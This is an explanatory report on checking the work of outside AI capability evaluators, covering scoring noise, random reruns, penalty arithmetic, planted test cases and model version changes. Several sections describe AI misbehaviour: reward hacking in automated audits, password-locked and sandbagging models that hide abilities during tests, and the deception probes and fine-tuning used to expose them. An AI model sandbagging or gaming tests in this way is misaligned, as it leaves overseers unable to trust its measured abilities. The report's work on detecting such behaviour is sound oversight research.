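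The computers used to run an evaluation can also affect its results. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one model on the same command-line tasks with six different limits on computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the model could solve problems in new ways, such as by installing large software packages. On a set of software repair tasks, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

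Anthropic also noticed, though it didn't measure this carefully, that scores changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers. A developer can reserve hardware for its tests more easily than an outside evaluator can. An overseer with privileged access might therefore get scores a few points higher than an outside evaluator, even if both tried equally hard. Agreements can limit the problem by stating both the resources each task is guaranteed and the point at which the system stops the task, as Anthropic recommends. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0 of its tasks.

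These measurements suggest that on a suite of several hundred tasks, noise and hardware differences can explain a gap of a few points, but not one of 30 points. Many tests of dangerous abilities have far fewer tasks, so noise alone could easily produce a 30-point gap on them.

### The rerun can be wrong too

Repeating one setup shows how much its results vary by chance, but two competent teams will also set up the same evaluation differently. The best evidence on this comes from tests in which AI models do the auditing. In a tool called Petri, an auditor model invents a situation and plays it out with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript.

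In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied the material auditors received before starting. Some got nothing extra, while others got either a real codebase to make their scenarios more realistic or transcripts of the tested model's past behavior on a related benchmark. They tried each option with two auditors and two tested models, for three kinds of bad behavior, and aimed for 20 audits of each combination. Three judge models scored the audits from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged their scores. The table gives the average scores for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to finish impossible coding tasks.

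| Auditor and tested model | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The same auditor could make Grok 4.5 look almost blameless or thoroughly dishonest, depending on what it had read. With no extra material, switching auditors also changed the score from 4.8 to 1.7. When Slater and colleagues replaced the transcripts with only the benchmark's abstract, most of the increase remained, so the auditors seem to have learned more from the description of the behavior than from the examples. With differently worded instructions for the same behavior, the transcripts made no difference. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviors, obeying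 harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad ideas.

The experiment measured what models tend to do, not what they are able to do, and only in coding. No humans checked the scores, and the AI judges agreed with one another only moderately. Tests of ability with a clear pass or fail may be less sensitive. Still, the codebase was supposed to improve the audits, but it lowered the scores with one auditor, so an overseer can't assume that its rerun is stronger just because it added something.

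A larger budget has more predictable effects, at least if the overseer uses it to search. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, let a Petri auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and explore several versions of each conversation. For all three models tested this way, the worst version showed more concerning behavior than an ordinary audit. When they used a similar budget to make the audits more realistic, concerning behavior increased in three of four models but decreased in GPT-5.5. A rerun that keeps the worst of many conversations will therefore tend to find more concerning behavior than an honest evaluator that had only one.

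Before judging anyone else, the overseer can measure this variation by having several teams do the same evaluation with full effort at the agreed standard. Suppose their results vary with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure) beyond what chance explains. With 26 runs on each side and a tolerance of 23 points, f would then be about 0.09 instead of 0.05. The overseer would have to raise the tolerance to 28 points to bring f back to 0.05, which would lower d to about 0.55. More runs would reduce the random noise but not the 10-point variation between teams.

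### Before any penalty

The overseer should fix the tolerance, the scoring rules, the tasks and the number of runs before the draw that decides which evaluations it will redo. Otherwise it could try several comparisons and report the one with the largest gap. With five independent comparisons at f = 0.05 each, the chance of at least one false flag is 23 percent. The overseer should also settle on its own prompts for the agreed standard before it sees the evaluator's score, so that it can't keep adjusting them until it beats that score. A wider tolerance lowers both f and d. With 26 runs on each side, raising the tolerance from 23 to 30 points cuts f from 0.05 to about 0.015 and d from 0.71 to 0.5.

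If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the evaluator should get a chance to explain it, for example by showing that its server crashed, that the developer withheld access or that the agreed standard was ambiguous. The evaluator should also see the overseer's transcripts, because the overseer's higher score may come from a model that cheated. Evaluators would have to file their logs with their reports, since logs submitted after a flag are easier to fake. Hearing explanations lowers f if honest evaluators can prove what went wrong, but it also lowers d if shirkers can give convincing excuses. If honest evaluators can explain 60 percent of their flags and shirkers 10 percent, f drops from 0.05 to 0.02 and d from 0.7 to 0.63.

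If the explanation doesn't account for the gap, the overseer should do a second rerun before imposing any penalty. This rerun should be larger than the first, since one of the same size would again miss many shirkers. The larger size is practical because second reruns would be rare. An evaluator that does 40 honest evaluations a year would face one about once in six years. With 50 runs on each side, the second rerun would confirm 92 percent of real gaps of this size and 5 percent of false ones.

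| Stage (based partly on invented figures) | Detection probability (d) | False-flag probability (f) |
|---|---|---|
| One rerun, with the tolerance fixed in advance | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| After the evaluator's explanation | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| After a larger second rerun | 0.58 | 0.001 |

When an evaluator shirks and misses something in one evaluation out of 40, the two later stages reduce the share of penalties that fall on honest work from nearly three-quarters to about 6 percent.

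That figure assumes that errors in the second rerun are independent of errors in the first. If half of the remaining false flags came from a lasting difference, such as faster hardware at the overseer's site, the second rerun would repeat them. The final f would be about 0.01, and about 40 percent of the penalties would still fall on honest work. A different team should therefore do the second rerun, on different machines and without knowing the result of the first.

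## Evaluators who guess the right answer, and tests with known answers

If most models lack the tested ability, an evaluator that writes "not found" without looking will usually agree with the overseer's rerun, however good the rerun is. The $462,000 penalty in the invented example doesn't account for this.

Let h be the share of evaluations in which full effort would have found something. A redo flags a shirked evaluation with probability d if there was something to find, but only with probability f, as for honest work, if there wasn't. Shirking therefore raises the chance of a flag after a redo by only h(d − f), and the deterrence condition becomes

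p·h(d − f)F ≥ g

| Share of evaluations with something to find (h) | Smallest penalty that deters shirking at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 100% | $462,000 |
| 50% | $923,000 |
| 20% | $2.3 million |
| 5% | $9.2 million |
| 1% | $46 million |

At h = 5%, a penalty of $462,000 would not deter shirking even if the overseer redid every evaluation, because shirking would save the evaluator $60,000 and add only $15,000 to its expected penalty. Flags would also be poor evidence of shirking. At p = 0.2, an honest evaluator gets an average of 0.40 flags a year, and one that shirks on all 40 evaluations gets 0.66. The overseer would need about 30 years of results to have a 70% chance of catching the shirker with a 5% chance of blaming the honest evaluator.

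Evaluators can also make educated guesses. Suppose half of the 40 models are small or old, with h = 1%, and the other half are newer, with h = 9%. An evaluator that shirks only on the first half misses one ability every five years on average, and deterring it would take the full $46 million. Shirking does the least harm where it is hardest to deter, but a miss on one model in a hundred may still be too many if the ability is building a biological weapon.

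### Scores instead of verdicts

A numerical score is harder to guess than a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose an evaluation has 20 tasks, and the developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves 15. The model solves 4 if the evaluators make little effort and 9 if they make a full effort. The verdict is "not found" either way, but a full-effort redo would score 25 percentage points higher than a low-effort evaluation. The overseer can therefore catch shirking even when the model isn't dangerous. If effort noticeably raises the score in 60 percent of evaluations, the penalty needed at p = 0.2 is about $769,000 instead of $9.2 million.

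This doesn't help if the tasks are so hard that the model scores zero whatever the evaluator does. An evaluator could also run a few tasks and estimate the rest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a method from human testing that estimates a test-taker's ability while allowing for how hard each question is. It re-estimates a model's ability from 40 questions and compares the result with past estimates, to catch models that are underperforming or that someone has swapped. An evaluator could use a similar short test to estimate the scores on a long one, but this would only save it from running the remaining tasks. If its prompts were poor, the estimate would be too low, and a rerun with better prompts would show that.

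The same method gives the probability of each pattern of right and wrong answers. In human testing, an unlikely pattern can point to cheating or carelessness. An overseer should therefore ask for the result of each task, since someone who makes up results may report that the model failed easy tasks and solved hard ones.

### Why not reward evaluators for agreeing?

The overseer could try to avoid reruns by giving each model to several evaluators and paying them more when their reports match. This approach, known as peer prediction, is attractive because nobody has to know the right answer.

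*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) explains why it can fail. The paper's main example is a class in which students grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and formatting, which takes almost none. In the paper's model, every student who glances at an essay gets the same impression of it, and that impression is unrelated to the essay's quality.

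If everyone else grades by formatting, a student who reads carefully does more work and agrees with the others less often, so no student has a reason to switch. The students may all be better off grading by formatting. Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the students' reports can always prevent this, unless the rule's designer knows beforehand what pattern honest grades would follow. Their proof considers a case where formatting varies from essay to essay in the same statistical pattern as careful grades would. Payments depend only on the reports, so students earn the same either way, and those who skip the reading save the effort.

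The easiest answer for AI evaluators to agree on is "not found". Some payment rules discourage this by paying less for agreement on a common answer. But evaluators could then agree on an answer that varies by model, such as reporting "found" for any model near the top of a public leaderboard. They might settle on this without talking to one another.

Gao and colleagues' alternative is close to random re-performance. With some probability, a trusted reviewer such as a teaching assistant also grades the essay, and the student's reward depends on matching the reviewer. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. What the other students do no longer matters. Careful work is worthwhile for the student if the checking rate, multiplied by the extra reward that care earns in a check, is at least enough to make up for the effort. This is the deterrence condition in another form. Gao and colleagues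 report that a system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding rewards for agreement to trusted reviews doesn't reduce the number of reviews needed, for any peer-prediction rule they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the pattern. In an invented example, careful work costs an evaluator $60,000 more than guessing and earns it $300,000 more when a trusted reviewer checks. If the evaluator gets fixed pay for unchecked work, a checking rate of 20 percent is enough. Suppose unchecked work instead earns a bonus for agreeing with other evaluators, who are all guessing, and careful work reduces that bonus by $30,000 on average. The checks then have to make up for that loss too, so the rate has to rise to about 27 percent before the evaluator will stop guessing.

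Their result assumes that someone who knows a check is coming would rather work than guess. They point out that if people could get a signal without working, and it always gave the right answer, no amount of checking would make anyone work. When h is 5 percent, always writing "not found" is nearly as good as having that signal. One reward they analyze subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so an evaluator that always writes "not found" earns nothing on average. But even if reviewers and honest evaluators never made mistakes, honest work would earn only 9.5 percent of the maximum reward on average. With a 20 percent checking rate, the maximum reward would have to be about $3.2 million.

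Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, are more optimistic about rewarding agreement. They measure a payment rule by the share of tasks an overseer would have to check at random to motivate people equally well. In one simulation, where 50 workers did 50 tasks each and five workers did every task, simple rewards for agreement motivated a moderate level of effort better than checking 60 percent of the tasks.

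Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three assumptions by Gao and colleagues. The first is that pay adds up task by task, whereas Xu and colleagues pay workers by rank, which usually motivates them for less money. The second is that the size of the rewards is fixed, although larger rewards would allow fewer checks. The third is that all workers who make no effort see the same signal, whereas in the simulation they answer at random and agree only by chance. Xu and colleagues accept that the criticism could still be very strong where such a signal is easy to observe, such as when people rate chatbot answers by how authoritative they sound.

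Tests for rare abilities seem to be such a case, because every evaluator knows that "not found" is the likely answer. Rewarding agreement is also more expensive, because it means hiring a second evaluator for every model. In the invented example, that would cost $100,000 per evaluation, while redoing a fifth of evaluations costs an average of $30,000 per evaluation.

### Planting the answer

An overseer that doesn't know which models have a dangerous ability can include a few that it knows have one. These planted cases are models or tasks with a known hidden ability, which the overseer gives to the evaluator as if they were ordinary work.

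*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) provides a theory for this. An earlier draft (Rahman, 2010) starts with the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and pays Bob to count the till every night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he will give that report without counting. If she pays him the same either way, he has no reason to count. Unlike the owners and taxpayers in theories of costly state verification, Bob doesn't know the truth until he does the work.

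In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the till to know which answer will get him paid. Rahman notes that similar schemes are common. US airport security projects images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, for example, and shops hire people to pose as customers.

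In a more formal version, a correct answer earns a larger payment when that answer is rarer. Suppose 5 percent of cases are planted and looking costs the evaluator $60,000 per case. Rahman's formula pays about $63,000 for a correct "not found" and $1.2 million for a correct "found". An evaluator that always gives the same answer averages $60,000 per case, whichever answer it picks. One that looks averages $120,000 and keeps $60,000 after the cost of looking, so slightly larger payments would make looking the better choice.

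An overseer of AI evaluations can't copy this exactly, because it doesn't know the right answer for ordinary models. But it can discourage evaluators from guessing "not found" by penalizing them for missing a planted ability, and prevent them from guessing "found" by requiring proof, such as a transcript of the model getting into the practice network.

Suppose the overseer plants 2 of the 40 cases, and that honest evaluators miss a planted ability 10 percent of the time and shirkers 95 percent. The smallest penalty that deters shirking is

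$60,000 / (0.05 × 0.85) ≈ $1.4 million

| Yearly checks (invented, with h = 5%) | Average flags for an honest evaluator | Average flags for one that always shirks | Smallest penalty that deters shirking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 random redos | 0.40 | 0.66 | $9.2 million |
| 2 planted cases | 0.20 | 1.90 | $1.4 million |
| Both | 0.60 | 2.56 | $1.2 million |

Two planted cases also identify a habitual shirker much better than eight redos do. A habitual shirker would miss both cases 90 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for an honest evaluator. An honest evaluator would still miss at least one in 19 percent of years and lose an average of $282,000 a year in penalties.

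The overseer should give each case a 5 percent chance of being planted, rather than plant exactly two cases every year. With exactly two, an evaluator that had found both by June could safely shirk until December.

### Can a planted model pass as ordinary work?

This arithmetic holds only if evaluators cannot recognize a planted model with little effort, and if honest work usually reveals what is hidden in the model. Experiments on models with hidden abilities provide some evidence on both points.

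*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to build such a model. The researchers trained it to copy a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. An evaluator without the password sees what looks like an ordinary weak model.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning, without using the password. A single good example often recovered most of the lost performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on examples from a mediocre model often left performance well below the locked model's real level. When the researchers had no good examples and could only reward correct answers, they still recovered most of the ability to write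 code. They did worse on math, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which ones. The testers had 160 person-hours without training the models, then another 80 in which they could train them.

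| Model | What it was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Hid its ability on hacking tasks | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits of speech | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | Wrongly accused | Cleared |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |

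Without training the models, the testers got one of the five right. They wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident a company should release. Cedar was imitating a real, weaker model, and they found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. When they trained the models, they got two right. They showed Cedar one correct solution by a stronger model, and its scores rose sharply on many tasks. The same method would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, but the testers ran out of time to try it.

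A planted model can therefore look ordinary, at least to one team. But that team missed one of the two sandbagging models at each stage despite trying hard. If honest evaluators missed half of the planted cases, the penalty would have to be about $2.7 million. An honest evaluator would then expect to lose that much every year, which is more than the $2.4 million it could save by shirking on everything.

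That comparison is probably too pessimistic. The testers had to decide whether a model was hiding something, which is harder than getting it to perform. Training raised Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points even though Baobab wasn't hiding anything, so a higher score doesn't prove sandbagging. An evaluator facing a planted case only has to report what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example always restored the hidden performance. Planted models would therefore be a fair test if the agreement required evaluators to fine-tune on every type of task. If it allowed only prompting, honest evaluators might miss nearly as many planted models as shirkers do.

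The evidence is also thin. Taylor and colleagues built ten models, including five easier ones for a trial round, and tested them on a single team. Both sandbagging models in the table came from the same original model. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a model might hide abilities in more complicated ways than a password rule.

### Recognizing planted models cheaply

A shirker could try to identify the planted models and do honest work only on those. If it recognized half of them, the penalty would have to double to $2.8 million, and if it recognized 90 percent, the penalty would have to be $14 million.

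The easiest method is to ask the model. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models 11 yes-or-no questions about whether they sandbag. An unmodified Llama-3.3-70B, the model from which Taylor's team made both Cedar and Oak, wrongly answered yes to three, including one about whether it hid its ability on hacking tasks when it had tools. Three other unmodified models answered all 11 correctly. A shirker that relied on this method would sometimes do honest work on the wrong model, but that wouldn't be a problem for an overseer.

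An evaluator with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, has better options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes how Tice and colleagues add random noise to the weights, which can disrupt the hiding while leaving much of the ability intact. Taylor's testers also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes flagged Cedar on many tasks, but the testers didn't trust them enough to act on the results. Odd habits such as double negatives also set off the probes in harmless Baobab.

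The overseer could avoid password locks by planting a real model whose ability it has already established with careful elicitation. This model doesn't hide its ability, so a lazy evaluator would miss it for the same reasons as in an ordinary evaluation. But evaluators might recognize a model they had seen before. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a fingerprint test they could use, which compares a model's answers to selected questions with stored answers from known models. The overseer could instead take an ordinary evaluation and add one task that it has privately confirmed the model can solve, but it would have to do some of the elicitation itself.

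### What planted cases cost

Planted cases use up scarce evaluation work. The two in the example take $200,000 of honest evaluation, about 5 percent of the evaluator's year, and provide no information about a real model. The overseer must also pay to build the cases, and must withdraw the false reports before anyone uses them to decide on a release.

Deceiving evaluators may damage their trust in the overseer. The agreement can at least state that some cases will be planted, but evaluators who expect tricks may start to suspect them in ordinary cases too. Yew was a small model, and Taylor's testers found it suspicious partly because it performed no better than one.

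**Evaluators may focus on the kinds of cases the overseer plants.** If every planted model is password-locked, evaluators will learn to fine-tune on one good example and spend less time on tools and prompts. They could pass every planted case and still miss an ability that a better harness would have revealed. The overseer should vary how it hides abilities and keep randomly redoing some real evaluations, even though redos alone do little to deter guessing.

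**Secrets can leak.** Rahman acknowledges that his contract fails if the worker tells the monitor what the boss has secretly arranged. A developer usually supplies the models, so it may have to know which are planted, and it could warn an evaluator whose "not found" reports it likes. Keeping the secret from an evaluator who works for the developer would be even harder. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studies guardians who watch one another, care only about material rewards and can make corrupt deals with their neighbors in the chain. He concludes that monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. Real people have other motives, but his result is a good reason to tell as few people as possible which models are planted.

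A planted model with a dangerous ability also needs safe handling, since someone could steal it or discover its password. The overseer could lower this risk by training a model that anyone can already download to imitate a weaker one, as the builders of Cedar did, because a thief would then gain nothing new. Such a model might not pass for a developer's newest system, though, so it would work best in a mixed workload that includes small and older models.

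## When the model changes between the first test and the second

An overseer can tell missing effort apart from noise and better methods only if it retests the same model the evaluator tested. Developers often update their models, so a redo a few months later may run on a different one. The tasks, scoring and servers can also change. If the overseer then finds a gap between the two results, the evaluator can blame these changes and may be right.

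### What can change

A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. On January 29, 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model about twice the size. The company announced the switch in its changelog. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues had also detected it from outside the company (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

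**Safeguards and instructions** can change even if the weights don't. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 when rogue employees or a bad update altered the standing instructions of the chatbot Grok on X. For tests of dangerous abilities, new filters matter more. If a developer starts blocking hacking requests after an evaluation, a redo through the public service will find less than the evaluator should have found, so an evaluator who did too little may seem to have done enough. Server faults can also lower scores. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed. At their peak, they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

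**The tasks** can turn out to be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version of June 12 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original set. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. An evaluator that used the old version in April would have reported a lower score than an overseer that used the new one in July, even if both did the same work.

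Test suites also grow. METR (2026) expanded its set of software tasks from 170 to 228 in January and noted that its trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

**The analysis** can change after the model has finished every task. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that its software had wrongly penalized steep curves, which made the curves a little too flat and overstated the horizons of the strongest models. When METR fixed the mistake on March 3, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent.

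The same post shows that better performance can lower the estimate. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it toward longer tasks. An overseer whose better prompts only prevented careless mistakes could therefore report a shorter horizon than the evaluator did.

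Changes in scoring and analysis are the easiest to deal with. Lu and colleagues recommend rescoring the stored answers under each version of the answer key and scoring rules, which doesn't require running the model again. But if a correction changed the question itself, someone has to run the old model on the corrected question.

A model's **availability** can end. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still chat with the model and that others can request access through the API, the interface that programs use, but the company isn't committing to do the same for every model.

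### Three attempts out of ten, then six

UK AISI built a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

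In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts at one simulation. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at another, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version couldn't complete.

AISI did both tests itself and concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. If an outside evaluator had done the first test and an overseer the second, the overseer would want to know whether the evaluator had missed something. But the doubling could have come from the update, from more effort or from chance.

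Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result like this by chance alone. There were nine successes in twenty attempts. If both versions were equally good, at least six of the nine would fall among the later ten attempts with a probability of

31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.18

The denominator is the number of ways to choose which nine of the twenty attempts succeed, and the numerator counts those with six or more in the second group. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would still appear almost one time in five, which is too often for an overseer that wants a false-flag probability of 0.05. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, though that comparison also uses few attempts.

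The twenty attempts can't rule out effort as an explanation either. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in both rounds, and the April model was still making progress at that limit. If an overseer had allowed more tokens, that model might have scored higher without any update.

### Testing both versions with both methods

To separate the effect of the model update from the effect of stronger elicitation, the overseer can test both the old and new versions with both the original method and a stronger one. Suppose the evaluator reported 30 percent for the old version. On the new version, the overseer gets 50 percent with the original method and 60 percent with the stronger one.

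| Invented success rates | Original method | Stronger method |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30% | ? |
| New version | 50% | 60% |

The update seems to account for 20 points of the 30-point gap, and the stronger elicitation method for the other 10. Those 10 points suggest the evaluator made too little effort only if it had agreed to use that method.

This calculation assumes that the stronger method helps both versions equally. The evaluator could only test the old version, so what it missed is the difference between 30 percent and the empty cell, which is the old version's score with the stronger method. If that score were 40 percent, the evaluator would have missed 10 points, as estimated. But the new version may respond more to elicitation. If the old version still scored 30 percent with the stronger method, the evaluator would have missed nothing, and the overseer would be blaming it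 for missing an ability that the model didn't have yet. The estimate could also be too low. If the old version scored 55 percent with the stronger method, the evaluator would have missed 25 points.

Google's Naptime tests provide a real but extreme example. Suppose an evaluator had given GPT-3.5 Turbo 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tasks with Meta's plain prompt, and it had scored 0.19. Suppose also that the overseer could only rerun the tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.20 with that prompt and 1.00 with Naptime. The overseer would have attributed 0.01 of the increase to the newer model and 0.80 to the evaluator's poor method, although a better method would have raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by only 0.02.

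Two versions of one model usually differ less than that. But AISI also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so an overseer that skips the empty cell will probably tend to blame evaluators too much.

Filling in all four cells takes many runs. With f = 0.05 and d = 0.7, the overseer needs about 230 runs on each side to tell 50 percent from 60 percent. To tell whether the stronger method helps one version 10 points more than the other, it needs over 400 runs in each cell. That is far too many for a test like The Last Ones, where one attempt can use 100 million tokens. In practice, the overseer can only divide up large gaps.

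### When the old version is gone

If the developer has deleted the old version, the overseer can't fill in the empty cell or check the reported 30 percent with a like-for-like rerun. Running the new version would still show the developer what its current model can do, but a fair overseer would have to drop the case against the evaluator.

This weakens deterrence. If the overseer can still redo only half of the evaluations it selects on the original version, the effective redo rate in the invented example falls from 20 to 10 percent, and the smallest penalty that deters shirking doubles to $923,000.

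The overseer could avoid raising the penalty by drawing more evaluations until it has eight that it can redo. This would cost little, because the overseer can check whether a version still exists before spending $150,000 on a redo. But it works only if evaluators can't predict which versions will disappear. If an evaluator knows that 20 of its 40 models are early versions that the developer will soon overwrite, it can shirk on those 20 and save $1.2 million a year without risk, however large the penalty.

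An evaluator can plan to use the excuse that "the model changed" even if the old version still exists. It can do its worst work on models that are about to be updated and leave the exact version out of its report, so that nobody can later tell which one it tested. A developer that wants "not found" reports can help by releasing an update soon after the test. If this excuse cleared half the flags against shirkers and none of those against honest evaluators, d would fall from 0.7 to 0.35 and the penalty would have to be $1 million.

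The overseer should therefore accept the excuse only from an evaluator that recorded which version it tested. If that version has disappeared, the developer should pay, because an outside evaluator can't control what the developer stores. If the evaluator works for the developer, this rule also removes the developer's incentive to delete the evidence.

### Keeping the old version

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic describes this as a small, low-cost step. Keeping old models available to the public is more expensive, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served. An overseer needs only the promise to keep the weights and the right to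 have a stored model run for a few weeks.

The commitment doesn't cover early versions that a developer gives to testers and then trains further, unless they are also in significant internal use. An overseer would need those versions most, because evaluators often test before release. To repeat a test exactly, the overseer needs the weights and also the standing instructions, filters, server software and settings that the evaluator's version ran with. An agreement could require the developer to store all of these for every evaluation for a set period, such as a year.

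**A deadline for redos** reduces the need for storage. Two sets of measurements give a rough idea of how quickly models change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to customers. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. In the later paper by Chauvin and colleagues, 8 of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days. If changes happen at random and at a steady average rate, these figures imply the following chances that an endpoint will have changed by the time of a redo.

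| Time until the redo | Based on the 189 endpoints | Based on the 53 endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2% | 7% |
| 30 days | 7% | 19% |
| 90 days | 19% | 47% |
| 1 year | 58% | 93% |

Most of the changes involved models that hosting companies serve and whose weights anyone can download, and some may have been changes to servers. A developer's unreleased models could change much faster. Still, a redo within a month seems far safer than one within a year. In Gujarat, India, rechecks of factory pollution came only about ten days after the first measurements, but an overseer of AI evaluations might struggle to match that. A stronger rerun can easily take several weeks, and the developer would have to keep the model unchanged until the rerun was finished.

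**Drawing the sample early** would let the overseer test the same version of the model at the same time as the evaluator. The overseer would choose its eight evaluations before the evaluator files any reports, but keep the choice secret, because an evaluator that knew which eight were chosen would work properly only on those. A secret draw is harder for the public to check than a lottery held after the reports are in.

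A cryptographic commitment solves part of this problem. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which examines weak points in cryptographic certificates for AI models, describes a commitment as a calculation on a message and a random number. Nobody can work out the message from the published result, and whoever published it can't later pretend that the message was different. The overseer could publish a commitment to its list of eight evaluations and reveal the list after the reports are in. Without the random number, an evaluator could discover the list by running the calculation on every possible choice of 8 evaluations out of 40, since there are only about 77 million. The commitment would show that the overseer had stuck to its list, but not that it had chosen the list at random.

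With an early draw, the overseer also can't concentrate on reports of "not found", because it doesn't know the results yet. That is a small loss when nearly all reports are "not found". A bigger risk is that the developer, which has to provide access to the eight models, warns the evaluator. If the developer had to store all 40 versions instead, it wouldn't learn which ones the overseer had drawn, so it couldn't warn the evaluator.

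### Proving that it is the same model

An overseer can't tell from similar scores that it has the right version. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that tests of a model's behavior can't verify that the company is serving the expected version.

If the developer cooperates, the simplest way to prove that the model hasn't changed is to use a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anything in the file changes, the hash changes too. The evaluator records the hash of the weights it tested, and the overseer compares it with the hash of the weights it receives. Someone still has to check that the hash belongs to the model that is running.

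*Attestable Audits* (2025) runs the test inside secure hardware, which signs a statement linking the hash of the model and the test to the result. When the company later loads a model for its users, the hardware checks the hash again and stops if it doesn't match. But the test can run only on smaller or compressed models, so the company has to convince people that the full model would do about the same. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a different paper with almost the same title, uses secure versions of Nvidia's graphics chips to link the hash of secret weights to a benchmark score without revealing the weights.

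*IMMACULATE* (2026) applies random checks to individual answers. The company publishes a commitment to its model, and its server records some of the model's internal calculations with every answer, at about a kilobyte per token. An auditor sends an ordinary request, waits for the answer, and only then identifies itself and asks for proof that the promised model produced the answer. The company can't prepare for the check because it doesn't know which request will be the auditor's.

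These methods can expose a false claim that the model changed, because matching hashes show that the weights are the same. But a hash of the weights doesn't cover filters or standing instructions. A trivial update changes the hash as completely as a major one does, and nobody can use the hash to recover a model that the developer deleted.

### Detecting a change from outside

Without the developer's help, an overseer has to check the model's answers for signs that the model has changed. Researchers have recently made such checks much cheaper.

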